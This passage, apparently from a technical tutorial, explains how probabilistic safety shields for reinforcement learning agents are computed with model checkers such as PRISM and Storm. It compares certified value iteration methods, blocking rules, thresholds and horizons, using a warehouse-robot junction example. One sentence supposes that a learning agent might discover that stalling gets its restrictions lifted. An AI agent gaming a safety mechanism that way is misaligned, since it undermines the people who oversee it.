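Such failures occur in real tools. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) ran several model checkers on an MDP with 41 states where the correct probability is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another tool, MRMC, returned 0. Other researchers had designed this family of MDPs to expose the problem, but Baier and colleagues also found inaccurate results in standard benchmarks. In most practical models, value iteration converges quickly enough for the usual test to work, but users can't tell from the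 output when the test has failed.

### Certified bounds for unlimited runs

A certified method returns either upper and lower bounds on the true risk or a single value within a guaranteed distance of it. Three such methods are common, and the ramp shows how they differ.

Interval iteration runs the recursion twice, once with values that rise from 0, as before, and once with values that fall from 1. The true risk always lies between the two values, so the program can safely stop when the gap is smaller than the tolerance. At the junction, the upper value drops to 0.05 in the first round, because the robot can take the road, and the lower value reaches the same value in the seventh. On the ramp, the gap shrinks by only one millionth of its size in each round, so reducing it to one millionth takes almost 14 million rounds, but the program cannot stop early with a wrong answer.

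Before the iteration starts, the tool analyses the model's graph to find all states from which some policy avoids a violation with certainty, and sets their values to 0. Without this step, the upper sequence can stay above the minimal risk. For example, if waiting at the junction were harmless, the robot could avoid a crash by waiting forever, so its minimal risk would be 0. But the upper value would drop to 0.05 because of the road and stay there, since the value of waiting is just the junction's own current value.

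Sound value iteration computes its bounds from x, the probability that a violation has happened within k steps, and y, the probability that the outcome is still open. If the outcome is still open in a state like the original one, the process starts again, so the total risk is x + y·x + y²·x + …, which equals x / (1 − y). On the ramp, x is 0.0000005 and y is 0.999999 after one step, so the formula gives 0.5. In a larger model, this ratio differs between states. The smallest and largest ratios give the lower and upper bounds, and the program continues until the two are close enough. An MDP needs additional bookkeeping because the robot can choose between actions, but the principle is the same.

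Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration until the values seem to have settled. It then raises them slightly to guess an upper bound and checks the guess with another round of the recursion. If no state's value increases, the guess is a true upper bound, because the original values start below it and each round preserves this order, so they can never exceed it. If the check fails, the program continues value iteration with a stricter tolerance and tries again. On the ramp, a round turns a guess u into 0.0000005 + 0.999999 × u. This is larger than u whenever u is below 0.5, so every guess below the true risk of 0.5 fails the check.

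*What is the best algorithm for probabilistic model checking* (2022) compared such algorithms in Storm and mcsta, another model checker, and found optimistic value iteration clearly faster than sound value iteration on the vast majority of benchmarks. Optimistic value iteration is therefore a sensible first choice for a shield that limits risk over an unlimited run, where the tool offers it. PRISM still uses ordinary value iteration by default, and the option `-ii` switches it to interval iteration.

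Rounding can still affect a certified method, because computers store most probabilities only approximately. Storm's --exact option can avoid this by using fractions instead of rounded decimals, but it supports only some models and queries and may take much longer. Another solution is to prove that the program handles rounding correctly. *Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration* (2025) describes such a program, which its developers built into mcsta and found to be highly efficient.

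Q(s,a) is a weighted average of the risks of the next states, so the same weighted average of upper bounds on those risks is an upper bound on Q(s,a). After six rounds of interval iteration, the minimal risk at the junction lies between 0.0490 and 0.05, so the risk of waiting lies between 0.0585 and 0.0595. A cautious shield with a fixed limit compares that limit with the upper bound, 0.0595.

### From model checkers to shielding tools

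PRISM and Storm are general model checkers, and neither returns a finished shield. Both can produce a policy that achieves the minimal risk, but such a policy gives only one action per state, while a shield must allow every acceptable action. Pranger and Könighofer note that PRISM has no built-in way to export policies that leave several actions open. Whoever builds the shield therefore has to compute the risk of each action from the state values and then write the code that blocks actions.

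Storm makes this easier for Python users. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) build their models in Python with the Stormvogel library, so users don't have to learn PRISM's modelling language. Their example is a children's board game with about 22,500 states.

TEMPEST, which Pranger, Könighofer and two colleagues introduced in 2021, extends Storm to compute shields directly. It writes a lookup table to a file, which users initially had to read and connect to their learning program themselves. Pranger and Könighofer consider this extra work a main reason few reinforcement learning projects use shields. They released TempestPy in 2026 to remove this obstacle. This Python library works with Gymnasium, the interface that many learning programs use to communicate with a simulated environment.

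With TempestPy, the user supplies a PRISM file and a query such as the one for the junction. The library computes the risk of every action once, before training, and stores the results. The user then sets a risk threshold and chooses a pre-shield or a post-shield. For the junction with a three-step horizon and a threshold of 0.05, the pre-shield would let the robot wait or take the road.

| Tool | What it returns | What the builder still has to do |
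|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Minimal risk of the initial state or of all states; one safest policy | Export the transitions, compute action risks, write the shield |
| Storm | The same, with direct access from Python | Compute action risks in a short program, write the shield |
| TEMPEST | A lookup table for the shield | Read the table and connect it to the agent |
| TempestPy | Action risks and a working shield for Gymnasium | Supply the model, match observations to its states |

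TempestPy uses certified methods by default for MDPs and stochastic games. In a stochastic game, another agent may choose its moves to cause as much harm as possible, while the rest of the environment remains random. The recursion takes the maximum over that agent's moves in states where it is that agent's turn. This suits a builder without reliable counts of how the other agent behaves, though the shield may block more actions than necessary.

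Published timings are too sparse to rank the tools. Pranger and Könighofer report how agents performed under their shields, but not how long the shields took to compute. Volk and colleagues say that Storm excels in performance, but several of them develop Storm. Jansen and colleagues report times for Storm on one core of a desktop processor, with a ten-step horizon. Computing the shield took 584 seconds for a small PAC-MAN maze with one ghost and 19,941 seconds, or about five and a half hours, for their largest maze, which had four ghosts. They split the work into small models, 5,912 for the small maze and 269,426 for the large one, so each model took roughly a tenth of a second.

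TempestPy lists every state individually, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this restricts it to small state spaces. The user also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, for example by rounding a position to the nearest grid cell. If this function picks the wrong state, the shield looks up the wrong risks, even if the tool computed them accurately. For MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds, Pranger and Könighofer avoid this problem by generating the PRISM model automatically from the environment. A robot in a real warehouse has no such generator, so its builder has to write and test the translation.

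## Choosing the blocking rule and its threshold

Once every action has a risk, the builder needs a rule that decides which risks are acceptable. Three rules are in common use:

Absolute rule: allow a in s if Q_k(s,a) ≤ λ

Relative rule: allow a in s if δ · Q_k(s,a) ≤ V_k(s)

Additive rule: allow a in s if Q_k(s,a) ≤ V_k(s) + ε

The absolute rule uses the same limit λ in every state. The other two set the limit somewhat above the risk of the state's safest action. In the relative rule, which defines a δ-shield, an action may be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one, where δ lies between 0 and 1. For example, δ = 0.5 permits twice the lowest risk, and δ = 0.3 permits about 3.3 times. A larger δ therefore makes the shield stricter, whereas a larger λ or ε makes it more permissive.

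At the junction, the three-step risks are 0.0199 for waiting, 0.05 for the road and 0.3 for the aisle. With λ = 0.02, only waiting passes. The same is true with δ = 0.5, because the road's product, 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, is more than 0.0199, and the aisle's is higher still. With δ = 0.3, the road also passes, with a product of 0.015, but the aisle still fails at 0.09. The additive rule allows only waiting with ε = 0.01, which sets the limit at 0.0299, and allows both waiting and the road with ε = 0.04, which sets it at 0.0599.

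| Rule | Only waiting passes | Waiting and the road pass | Everything passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | λ from 0.0199 to just under 0.05 | λ from 0.05 to just under 0.3 | λ of 0.3 or more |
| Relative | δ above 0.398 | δ from about 0.067 to 0.398 | δ of 0.066 or less |
| Additive | ε below 0.0301 | ε from 0.0301 to just under 0.2801 | ε of 0.2801 or more |

In a single state, then, the choice of rule hardly matters, because the builder can get the same result from any of them. It matters when one setting has to work in thousands of states. The settings λ = 0.05, δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.04 all let the robot wait or take the road at the junction. In other states they lead to very different limits:

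| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk allowed, λ = 0.05 | Highest risk allowed, δ = 0.3 | Highest risk allowed, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0033 | 0.041 |
| 0.0199 | 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.0599 |
| 0.1 | No action passes | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | No action passes | 1 | 0.34 |

The relative rule becomes looser as the agent's situation gets more dangerous. Once the safest action has a risk of δ or more, the rule blocks nothing, because risk is at most 1 and δ times any action's risk therefore can't exceed the safest action's risk. With δ = 0.3, a robot whose best option has a 30% chance of a crash may also choose an action that crashes for certain. The absolute rule becomes stricter as the danger increases. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that tests shields on a simulated self-parking car, Cano Córdoba (2025) counts this as the main advantage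 of an absolute threshold. The last two rows of the table show the absolute rule's main disadvantage.

### When no action passes

With λ = 0.01, the absolute rule blocks all three actions at the junction. In the aisle, any λ below 0.3 blocks the crossing, which is the robot's only action there. The shielded model then has a deadlock. A real robot must still do something in such a state. Even stopping is an action with a risk, and the model may not include it.

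An absolute rule therefore needs a fallback, and the natural one is to allow the safest action whenever no action meets the limit. In their paper on online shielding, Könighofer and colleagues do this by switching to the relative rule with δ = 1 in the affected state, which leaves only the actions with the lowest risk. Brorholt and colleagues instead fall back on the additive rule, which allows actions with a risk up to 0.01 above the lowest. With either fallback, λ limits the agent only in states where some action meets it.

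A randomized policy needs a slightly different fallback, since the shield has to replace a set of probabilities. Heck and colleagues keep the agent's probabilities for the safest actions and scale them up until they add to 1. If the agent gave all of those actions zero probability, the shield picks among them at random.

The relative rule needs no fallback because δ is at most 1, so the safest action always passes. Jansen and colleagues use this to show that a δ-shield adds no deadlocks to the original model and leaves the minimal risk of every state unchanged. The second result matters because Q assumes safe behaviour, so the computed risks would be too low if the shield later blocked the safest action. The same argument covers the additive rule and the absolute rule with its fallback.

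The argument applies to risk over an unlimited run and can fail with a fixed horizon. The junction's three-step risk of 0.0199 comes from the plan to wait twice and then enter the aisle. But the shield recalculates the risk over the next three steps at every decision. When the robot reaches the third step, the shield rates the aisle at 0.3 and blocks it. With δ = 0.5, the robot can then only wait a third time, so its risk over the three steps is 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297, about 50% higher than the figure the shield originally used. Blocking the aisle is correct, and the plan to enter it looked good only because the horizon was short.

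A deadlock can also come from a programming mistake. Suppose the builder takes the risk of the safest action from the list V in the Storm script, which holds two-step risks. The shield then compares the three-step risk of waiting, 0.0199, with a two-step minimum of 0.01. With δ = 0.6, the shield blocks even waiting, because 0.6 × 0.0199 is about 0.012, which is more than 0.01. Taking the minimum of the action risks in the finished table is safer.

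Several shields used together can block every action, even if each one alone always allows at least one. Cano Córdoba gives the parking car a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian, and an action has to pass all of them. If the car could avoid one pedestrian only by braking and another only by accelerating, no action would pass, and the thesis doesn't define what the car would do then. This situation never came up in the experiments, because full braking is nearly always safe at parking speed. A builder who can't rely on an action that is nearly always safe should combine the risks into one number per action before applying the rule.

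### When the safest action has no risk

The relative rule's most serious weakness, shown in the first row of the table of limits, appears when the safest action has a risk of 0. The condition then becomes δ · Q ≤ 0, which no action with a positive risk can meet if δ is positive, however small. Setting δ to 0 allows every action, so no value of δ allows some risky actions while blocking others.

Over a one-step horizon, the junction is such a state. Entering the aisle has a risk of 0, waiting 0.01 and taking the road 0.05. Even with δ = 0.001, which allows actions with up to a thousand times the lowest risk, the robot may only enter the aisle. The additive rule with ε = 0.04 would also allow waiting, and the absolute rule with λ = 0.05 would allow all three actions.

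A longer horizon fixes the problem at the junction, but not in general. Suppose a warehouse robot can turn into an empty corridor, where nothing can reach it within the horizon, or pass a crossing where a forklift would have to make several unlikely turns to hit it. Because the corridor has zero risk, a δ-shield blocks the crossing even if its risk is only 0.0001. The rule then treats a tiny risk like a large one, as a classical shield does. This isn't rare. In the benchmarks of Heck and colleagues, some policy avoids violations altogether, and the δ-shield allowed no risky choices for any δ.

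The rule also behaves strangely when the lowest risk is just above zero, because adding the same risk to every action can make the shield more permissive. Suppose that every action at the junction carries an additional crash probability of 0.005, perhaps from a faulty wheel. Over one step, the aisle now has a risk of 0.005 and waiting has a risk of about 0.015. With δ = 0.3, the limit is 0.005 / 0.3, or about 0.017, so the shield now allows the robot to wait.

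A simple repair replaces V_k(s) in the rule with a small floor f whenever V_k(s) is lower than f. Any action with a risk of at most f/δ is then allowed in every state, and the relative rule still applies to riskier actions. With f = 0.001 and δ = 0.3, the warehouse robot may pass the crossing, because the risk of doing so is well below f/δ ≈ 0.0033. The designer must now choose f as well as δ.

### The same symbol for different rules

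A builder who copies a threshold from a paper has to check which rule it belongs to, and the paper's prose may not make this clear. Jansen and colleagues describe the additive rule in their introduction, where the shield blocks an action that increases the probability of a violation by more than δ. But their formal definition is the relative rule, and their remark that a high δ gives a stricter shield fits only that definition. Könighofer and colleagues repeat both the additive description and the relative definition.

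The two readings of δ give nearly opposite shields. A cautious builder who reads δ as an allowed increase in risk might set it to 0.02. At the junction, the additive rule would then allow only waiting. The relative rule at 0.02 would allow any risk up to 0.0199 / 0.02 = 0.995, which allows even the aisle. With δ = 0.3, the additive rule allows every action, while the relative rule blocks the aisle.

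Other texts apply the ratio to the probability of staying safe. Cano Córdoba allows an action if its highest achievable probability of avoiding the bad states is at least λ times that of the best action. To keep this number apart from the absolute limit, call it c. In terms of risk, the condition is:

1 − Q_k(s,a) ≥ c · (1 − V_k(s))

Rearranged, it becomes:

Q_k(s,a) ≤ V_k(s) + (1 − c) · (1 − V_k(s))

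When the minimal risk is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the rule is almost the additive rule with ε = 1 − c. The rule still works when the minimal risk is zero, where it allows any risk up to 1 − c. It also needs a very different threshold. At the junction, the probability of staying safe over three steps is 0.9801 for waiting, 0.95 for the road and 0.7 for the aisle. With c = 0.5, an action is allowed if its probability of staying safe is at least 0.49, so all three pass.

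| Ratio | On risk, three steps | On safety, three steps | On risk, one step | On safety, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Wait, road | All | Aisle | All |
| 0.5 | Wait | All | Aisle | All |
| 0.9 | Wait | Wait, road | Aisle | All |
| 0.97 | Wait | Wait | Aisle | Wait, aisle |

The thesis itself mixes up applying the ratio to the probability of staying safe with applying it to risk. Its worked example sets the ratio to 1/2 and supposes that the best policy reaches a bad state with a probability of 10%. It then calls any action safe enough if the agent can avoid the bad states with a probability of 20%. This action fails the thesis's own formula, which requires at least 45%, half of the best policy's 90% probability of avoiding them. The example makes sense if "avoided" is a slip for "reached" and the ratio applies to risk, since half of 20% is 10%. But the formula would allow a risk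 of up to 55%, so the example suggests a far stricter shield than the formula produces.

Cano Córdoba also notes that an absolute threshold is always at least as strict as a relative one with the same value. This is true when both apply to the probability of staying safe, but not when they apply to risk. If the best action is safe with probability 0.75, a threshold of 0.6 requires a safety probability of 0.6 under the absolute rule but only 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 under the relative one. For risk, an absolute limit of 0.3 allows the aisle at the junction, while a relative threshold of δ = 0.3 blocks it.

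Absolute thresholds have the same ambiguity, because an upper limit of 0.02 on risk corresponds to a lower limit of 0.98 on the probability of staying safe.

A rule can apply to single actions or to the agent's whole randomized choice. Heck and colleagues apply it to the randomized choice and compare the average risk of that choice with the limit. Suppose the robot at the junction waits with probability 0.9 and enters the aisle with probability 0.1. Its average three-step risk is 0.9 × 0.0199 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.048. With δ = 0.3 this choice passes, because 0.3 × 0.048 is about 0.014, which is below the limit. The robot then enters the aisle one time in ten, although the same δ would block entering as a single action.

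The most reliable check is to run the finished shield on a model as small as the junction and compare the actions it allows with those calculated by hand.

### Finding a workable threshold

An absolute limit is the easiest to justify to someone outside the project because it is a probability of harm. Jansen and colleagues suggest 0.5% as a sensible limit on a self-driving taxi's collision probability. But limiting the risk of each decision does not set the same limit on the risk of the whole trip. δ and ε do not directly represent a probability of harm, and Heck and colleagues describe δ as hard to tune.

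The lookup table of Jansen and colleagues stores risks rather than decisions, so the builder can try a new threshold without repeating the model checking. For each threshold, a short script can count the decision states in which the rule leaves only one action and those in which it blocks nothing. A useful threshold lies between those that leave one action almost everywhere and those that block almost nothing. The counts are more informative if the builder weights each state by how often the agent visits it, since a large model may consist mostly of states where no hazard is within reach.

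Sometimes no threshold is useful. In many of their benchmarks, Heck and colleagues found that an additive shield acted either like the classical shield or like no shield. The builder can then try another rule or use different thresholds in different states. Jansen and colleagues allow δ to vary by state and suggest restricting the agent to its safest actions in particularly critical situations. In a warehouse, the builder might set δ to 1 at the crossings near a crowded exit and to 0.3 elsewhere.

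A threshold that is too strict often keeps the agent from moving. At the junction with δ = 0.5, the robot may only wait. It never reaches the goal, and it isn't safe either, because a hundred waits lead to a crash with a probability of 63%. Jansen and colleagues therefore loosen the shield during the run. They lower δ slightly when the agent stops making progress and restore the old value as soon as it makes progress again.

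How fast the shield loosens can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose δ falls by 0.05 after every 20 steps without progress. The shield still blocks the road at δ = 0.45 and at δ = 0.40, where 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 is just above 0.0199. It allows the road at δ = 0.35, after 60 waits, by which time the robot has crashed with a probability of 45%. If δ falls after every 5 steps instead, the shield allows the road after 15 waits, by which time the crash probability is 14%. Both are worse than the 5% risk of taking the road at once, so loosening gradually makes sense only where standing still is nearly harmless.

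It also needs a lower bound, since at δ = 0.05 the shield allows the aisle too. An agent may also be stuck because it has learned a poor policy, not because the shield is too strict, and then loosening the shield adds risk without helping. A learning agent might also discover that stalling gets restrictions lifted.

Another solution from Jansen and colleagues is to build the agent's goal into the property, when temporal logic can express that goal. Suppose the robot at the junction must reach the goal within three steps without crashing. Waiting forever now counts as a failure. The risks become 0.0595 for waiting, 0.05 for the road and 0.3 for the aisle, so the road is safest. The δ of 0.5 that previously kept the robot from moving now allows it to take the road or wait, and still blocks the aisle.

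Könighofer and colleagues found milder effects of a strict threshold when they trained an agent to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first. The shield blocked moves whose risk of a collision was above an absolute limit, and in some runs it also penalised the agent for each blocked move. With a limit of 0.01, the agent earned slightly less reward in training than with 0.5. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the strict shield kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

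When the shield was removed after training with penalties, the agent trained with the loose limit of 0.5 collided considerably more often than the one trained with 0.01. A likely reason is that the loose shield blocked only the worst moves, so the agent received few warnings about the others. In a version of the game that rewarded more reckless play, the agents trained with limits of 0.5 and 0.01 won 741 and 776 of 1,000 games without a shield. With a strict shield in place during play, they won 925 and 919, a difference well within chance.

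If a shield never blocks an action, the threshold may be too loose or the agent may already be careful, and the log looks the same in both cases. To find out which, the builder can replace the agent with one that picks actions at random. If the shield still never blocks an action, even one step from a collision, something is wrong with the threshold, the computed risks or the translation from observations to states. With a relative rule, the builder should also check how often the minimal risk is δ or more, since the rule can't block anything in those states.

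## Choosing the horizon

A risk threshold means little until the builder chooses a horizon k. A longer horizon can include more violations, so an action's risk Q_k can rise with k but never fall. A limit of 0.05 can therefore be much stricter over 100 steps than over ten. Jansen and colleagues look ten steps ahead, Brorholt and colleagues look 100 steps ahead by default, and Heck and colleagues count violations over a run of any length.

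### Reasons for a fixed horizon

Jansen and colleagues give three reasons for stopping after a fixed number of steps. Over an unlimited run, the probability of a violation is often one. Model errors accumulate as the horizon grows. A short horizon also gives the model checker fewer states to analyse.

In a constructed example, a robot that never stops working drives through one of two corridors in every step. It collides with probability 0.0001 in the wide corridor and 0.001 in the narrow one. Over an unlimited run it will eventually collide whichever corridors it chooses, so both choices have a risk of 1 and no blocking rule based on that risk can treat them differently.

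| Horizon | Risk of the wide corridor | Risk of the narrow corridor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0108 | 1.09 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The relative rule becomes unreliable even at short finite horizons. With δ = 0.5, it blocks the narrow corridor up to k = 8 but allows it from k = 9, because the added risk of later steps makes the difference between the two choices small relative to the total. The additive rule works better because the gap between the risks stays close to 0.0009 at all three finite horizons.

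A builder can check whether a model has this problem. If the number of states is finite, the minimal risk of a state is below one exactly when the agent has some chance of reaching a state where it can avoid violations with certainty. The algorithm for classical shields finds these certainly safe states. If the agent can't reach any of them, every state it visits carries at least some fixed chance of a violation within a limited number of steps, so a violation is certain in an endless run. The junction model passes this test because the goal is a safe end, and so does any other task with a safe end, such as a delivery.

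A modeller can easily remove such an end by accident. A game of PAC-MAN ends once PAC-MAN has eaten all the dots, but Jansen and colleagues leave the dots out of their safety model, so in that model the chase never ends. If the ghosts always have some chance of cornering PAC-MAN, its long-run risk of being caught is one, even in a maze that a good player could clear in a few minutes.

If the model assigns at most a share e of each action's probability to the wrong outcomes, the k-step risk is wrong by at most k · e. For e = 0.001, that is 0.01 over ten steps and 0.1 over a hundred. This bound assumes that the agent meets the error at every step, and many agents don't, so model errors are a weaker argument for a short horizon than the bound suggests.

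If the earlier junction file gives waiting a crash probability of 0.01 instead of the true 0.03, the calculation over three steps understates the risk of waiting by 0.039, enough to make the shield rank waiting as safer than taking the road. Over an unlimited run, the safest plan after one wait is to take the road, so the error enters the calculation only once. The calculated risk of waiting is then 0.0595 instead of 0.0785. This error is about half as large, and taking the road is safest with either crash probability.

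A short horizon also introduces an error, because the calculation ignores any harm after step k. Galesloot and colleagues don't limit the number of steps and use their worst-case ranges to handle uncertain probabilities.

The saving in states is the most convincing of the three reasons, at least for large models. On an open grid, two agents can meet within ten moves each only if they start at most 20 moves apart. For each position of the robot, that leaves at most 841 positions of a forklift to consider, even if the grid has 10,000 places. A horizon of 20 moves raises that number to 3,281. The saving hardly matters on a small map, since even a thousand rounds of the recursion on the 24,000-state model take only 96 million multiplications. Extra steps matter more when the computation is done while the agent runs. In the Snake experiments of Könighofer and colleagues, the computing time grew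 exponentially with the horizon.

An unlimited horizon is therefore the better choice when the tool can solve the whole model and the agent can reach a certainly safe state. Bouton and colleagues used one for a car turning left, a task that ends once the car has cleared the junction. A robot that works all day among forklifts, or a model too large to solve whole, needs a fixed horizon, and the builder has to make sure it is long enough.

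### Two failures at the junction

At k = 1, the aisle has a risk of 0, so the relative rule blocks the other two actions. The robot then has to enter the aisle, and it crashes in 30% of runs. An unshielded robot that picked among the three actions at random would be safer, crashing in about 18% of runs.

At k = 2 the horizon covers the crossing, and the aisle's risk jumps to 0.3. Now waiting looks safest, and it continues to do so up to k = 6:

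| Horizon k | Wait | Take the road | Enter the aisle | Safest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0297 | 0.05 | 0.3 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.0394 | 0.05 | 0.3 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.0490 | 0.05 | 0.3 | Wait |
| 7 | 0.0585 | 0.05 | 0.3 | Take the road |
| 8 | 0.0595 | 0.05 | 0.3 | Take the road |

As at k = 3, the low figure for waiting comes from a plan that postpones the danger past the horizon. At k = 6, the robot would wait five times and then enter the aisle, with a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.0490. It never completes this plan, because the shield recomputes the risks before every step. If the shield allows only the safest action, the robot keeps waiting until it crashes, after 100 steps on average.

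At k = 7, the same strategy needs six waits. Their combined risk of 0.0585 is higher than the risk of taking the road, so the robot sets off instead. From k = 8 on, the risks equal those of an unlimited run.

How long the horizon has to be depends on how slowly the danger builds up. If a single wait leads to a crash with probability p, waiting stops looking safest once

1 − (1 − p)^(k−1) > 0.05

For p = 0.01, this happens at k = 7, for p = 0.001 at k = 53, and for p = 0.0001 at k = 514. The less dangerous a single wait is, the longer the horizon must be for the shield to detect that waiting makes no progress.

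### Danger beyond the horizon in larger environments

Brorholt and colleagues measured the effect of the horizon by training their agents with different horizons, from six steps upwards. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy for four of their five environments, with the average reward in brackets.

| Horizon | Safe or risky road | Gravity well | Aircraft | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
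| 6 | 40.1% (9.57) | 47.1% (24.61) | 8.2% (14.50) | 3.1% (6.42) |
| 25 | 40.1% (9.57) | 21.5% (22.16) | 8.3% (14.89) | 4.2% (5.71) |
| 75 | 40.1% (9.57) | 6.9% (13.55) | 8.3% (14.89) | 4.4% (4.39) |
| 100 | 0.0% (5.12) | 4.0% (8.27) | 8.3% (14.89) | 4.4% (5.27) |
| 125 | 0.0% (5.12) | 2.7% (5.21) | 8.3% (14.89) | 4.0% (5.37) |

In the environment with two roads, the agent makes one choice and then follows the road for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100, the shield blocked the risky road and the violations disappeared. This suggests that nearly all the violations come late on that road, because if they were spread evenly, the risk would pass the shield's 5% limit within about a dozen steps.

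As the horizon grew, the agent near the gravity well gradually became safer but lost most of its reward. Some of this happened because the risk limit stayed at 0.05, and a 5% limit over 125 steps is far stricter than a 5% limit over six. To isolate the effect of looking further ahead, a builder would have to raise the limit along with the horizon. For the aircraft and the ant, a longer horizon did not improve safety.

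A short horizon can also let the agent reach a state where no good action is left. With three or four ghosts, for example, the ten-step shield could not keep the ghosts from surrounding PAC-MAN.

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) tested even shorter horizons in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. They wrote 43 safety properties for 30 Atari games. Some are easy to meet, such as not overheating the gun in Assault, while others demand nearly perfect play, such as bowling a strike every time. The team first ran seven trained agents without a shield, from 30 starting states per game. Only 72 of the 301 agent-property pairs had no violations in any of the 30 runs. There were 24 properties that all seven agents violated, and only four that none did.

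Their shield uses no probabilities. After the start, the games are deterministic, so the shield can try sequences of actions in the game emulator and block any action that has no safe continuation up to the horizon. If it finds no safe sequence at all, it allows the agent's original choice. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so there can be almost 1.9 million five-step sequences. To save time, the shield first checks what the agent would do by itself and searches for alternatives only if that leads to a violation.

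Giacobbe and colleagues applied a five-step shield to two of the agents, called DQN and IQN after their learning methods. Without retraining, both then met all the properties that the researchers had classed as shallow, meaning that a player can still prevent the violation in the last ten frames before it. Three steps were enough for the properties they considered simple. But of the 43 properties, 26 for DQN and 21 for IQN failed in every run, with or without the shield.

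One of the bowling properties requires the player to hit at least one pin. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier, too many for a search through individual frames to cover. A better model would treat the whole throw as one action, which needs a horizon of only one step. Likewise, if entering and crossing the aisle at the junction are a single action with a crash probability of 0.3, even a one-step shield rates it correctly.

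### A procedure for setting k

Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decision states. With a shorter horizon, the agent may commit to a corridor before the shield has examined any of the choices at the other end. In their example grid, the robot takes four moves to get through a long corridor, so the horizon should cover at least five. If one other agent takes turns with the robot, five robot moves take at least ten transitions in a PRISM query. For Snake, they used a horizon of 15, and their first, simpler learning agent lost no training games to collisions.

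This advice gives only a starting point. At the junction, the robot is back at a decision one step after waiting, so the recommended minimum is k = 2, where waiting still looks safest. The builder should therefore raise k and record which actions the shield allows each time. At the junction, three different settings give:

| Horizon k | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | λ = 0.055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aisle | Aisle | All |
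| 2–3 | Wait | Wait | Wait, road |
| 4–5 | Wait, road | Wait | Wait, road |
| 6 | Wait, road | Wait, road | Wait, road |
| 7 or more | Wait, road | Road | Road |

Under the absolute rule, a longer horizon can only remove actions, until none is left and the shield uses its fallback. The relative rule can also allow removed actions again as the horizon grows, because the risk of the safest action rises too.

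The allowed actions can stay the same over a long range of horizons and then change, so a builder can't assume that they have settled just because they have stopped changing. With λ = 0.055, they are the same from k = 2 to k = 6, and in the experiment with the two roads nothing changed between 6 steps and 75. So k should at least cover the longest stretch that the agent can't abandon once it has begun, such as the 100 steps of the risky road. If the long-run risks are below one, the builder can also compare the allowed actions with those for an unlimited horizon. In a model where all risks eventually approach one, the allowed actions may never settle, and the builder has to choose a horizon long enough to cover the nearby hazards but short enough that the risk of later steps doesn't hide the differences between those hazards.

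The next check is for dead ends. Könighofer and colleagues warn that with a fixed horizon, the agent may end up where every available action is likely to cause a violation. PRISM can list such states:

```
filter(print, P>0.2 [ F<=20 "crash" ])
```

The condition holds in a state only if every policy has a risk above 0.2 there. For the junction model, the list contains the crash state and the aisle. If the shield allows an action that leads to a listed state with more than a small probability, the horizon is too short or the threshold is too loose. During test runs, the builder can also count how often an absolute rule needs its fallback, which happens when no action in a state meets the limit.

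Where the model has a region that is known to be safe, the builder can require the agent to be inside it by the end of the horizon. For a warehouse robot, the region might consist of parking bays that no forklift can enter. Könighofer and colleagues describe a related method, model predictive shielding, which lets an action through only if a backup policy could still reach a permanently safe state within k steps. In an MDP, the builder keeps the usual recursion but starts it with a risk of 1 for every state outside the region and 0 for every state inside. If the region has the label "safe", the corresponding query is:

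```
Pmax=? [ !"crash" U<=2 "safe" ]
```

U means "until", and the query returns the highest probability of reaching the region within two steps without a crash. The stricter risk is one minus this value.

With the goal as the safe region, the stricter risks at k = 2 are 0.0595 for waiting, 0.05 for the road and 0.3 for the aisle. These are already the values for an unlimited run, which the ordinary recursion reaches only at k = 8. Postponing the danger by waiting no longer lowers the computed risk, because a robot still at the junction when the horizon ends counts as having crashed.

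The stricter risk is an upper bound on the true risk, since an agent that reaches the region can stay safe from then on, and the ordinary k-step risk is a lower bound. If an absolute limit allows the same actions with both, a longer horizon will not change them, so the builder can stop increasing k. With λ = 0.055, the ordinary risks allow waiting at every horizon from 2 to 6 while the stricter ones block it, so the builder continues to k = 7, where both allow only the road.

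The region has to be reachable within the horizon, though. If the nearest parking bay is twelve moves away and the horizon covers ten, every action has a stricter risk of 1 and the shield cannot rank them. Some environments have no such region. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses safety critics to account for harm beyond the steps that its shield simulates. A safety critic is a learned estimate of future harm, so it can be used in place of the missing region, but unlike the stricter risk, it may also be too low.

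## What a limit on each action guarantees over a whole run

When a shield allows an action because its risk is at most λ, it guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most λ, provided the agent takes the safest available action at every later step. But the agent is free to take the riskiest allowed action again at its next decision, and the shield compares that action's risk with the full limit λ, regardless of the risks the agent has already taken.

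Jansen et al. acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may therefore violate the property with high probability. Brorholt et al. and Galesloot et al. deliberately ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable, since a shield without memory needs only one decision for each action in each state, however the agent got there. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall object that Jansen et al.'s method gives no formal guarantee for the agent's policy and may violate safety in practice.

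### How the risk builds up at the junction

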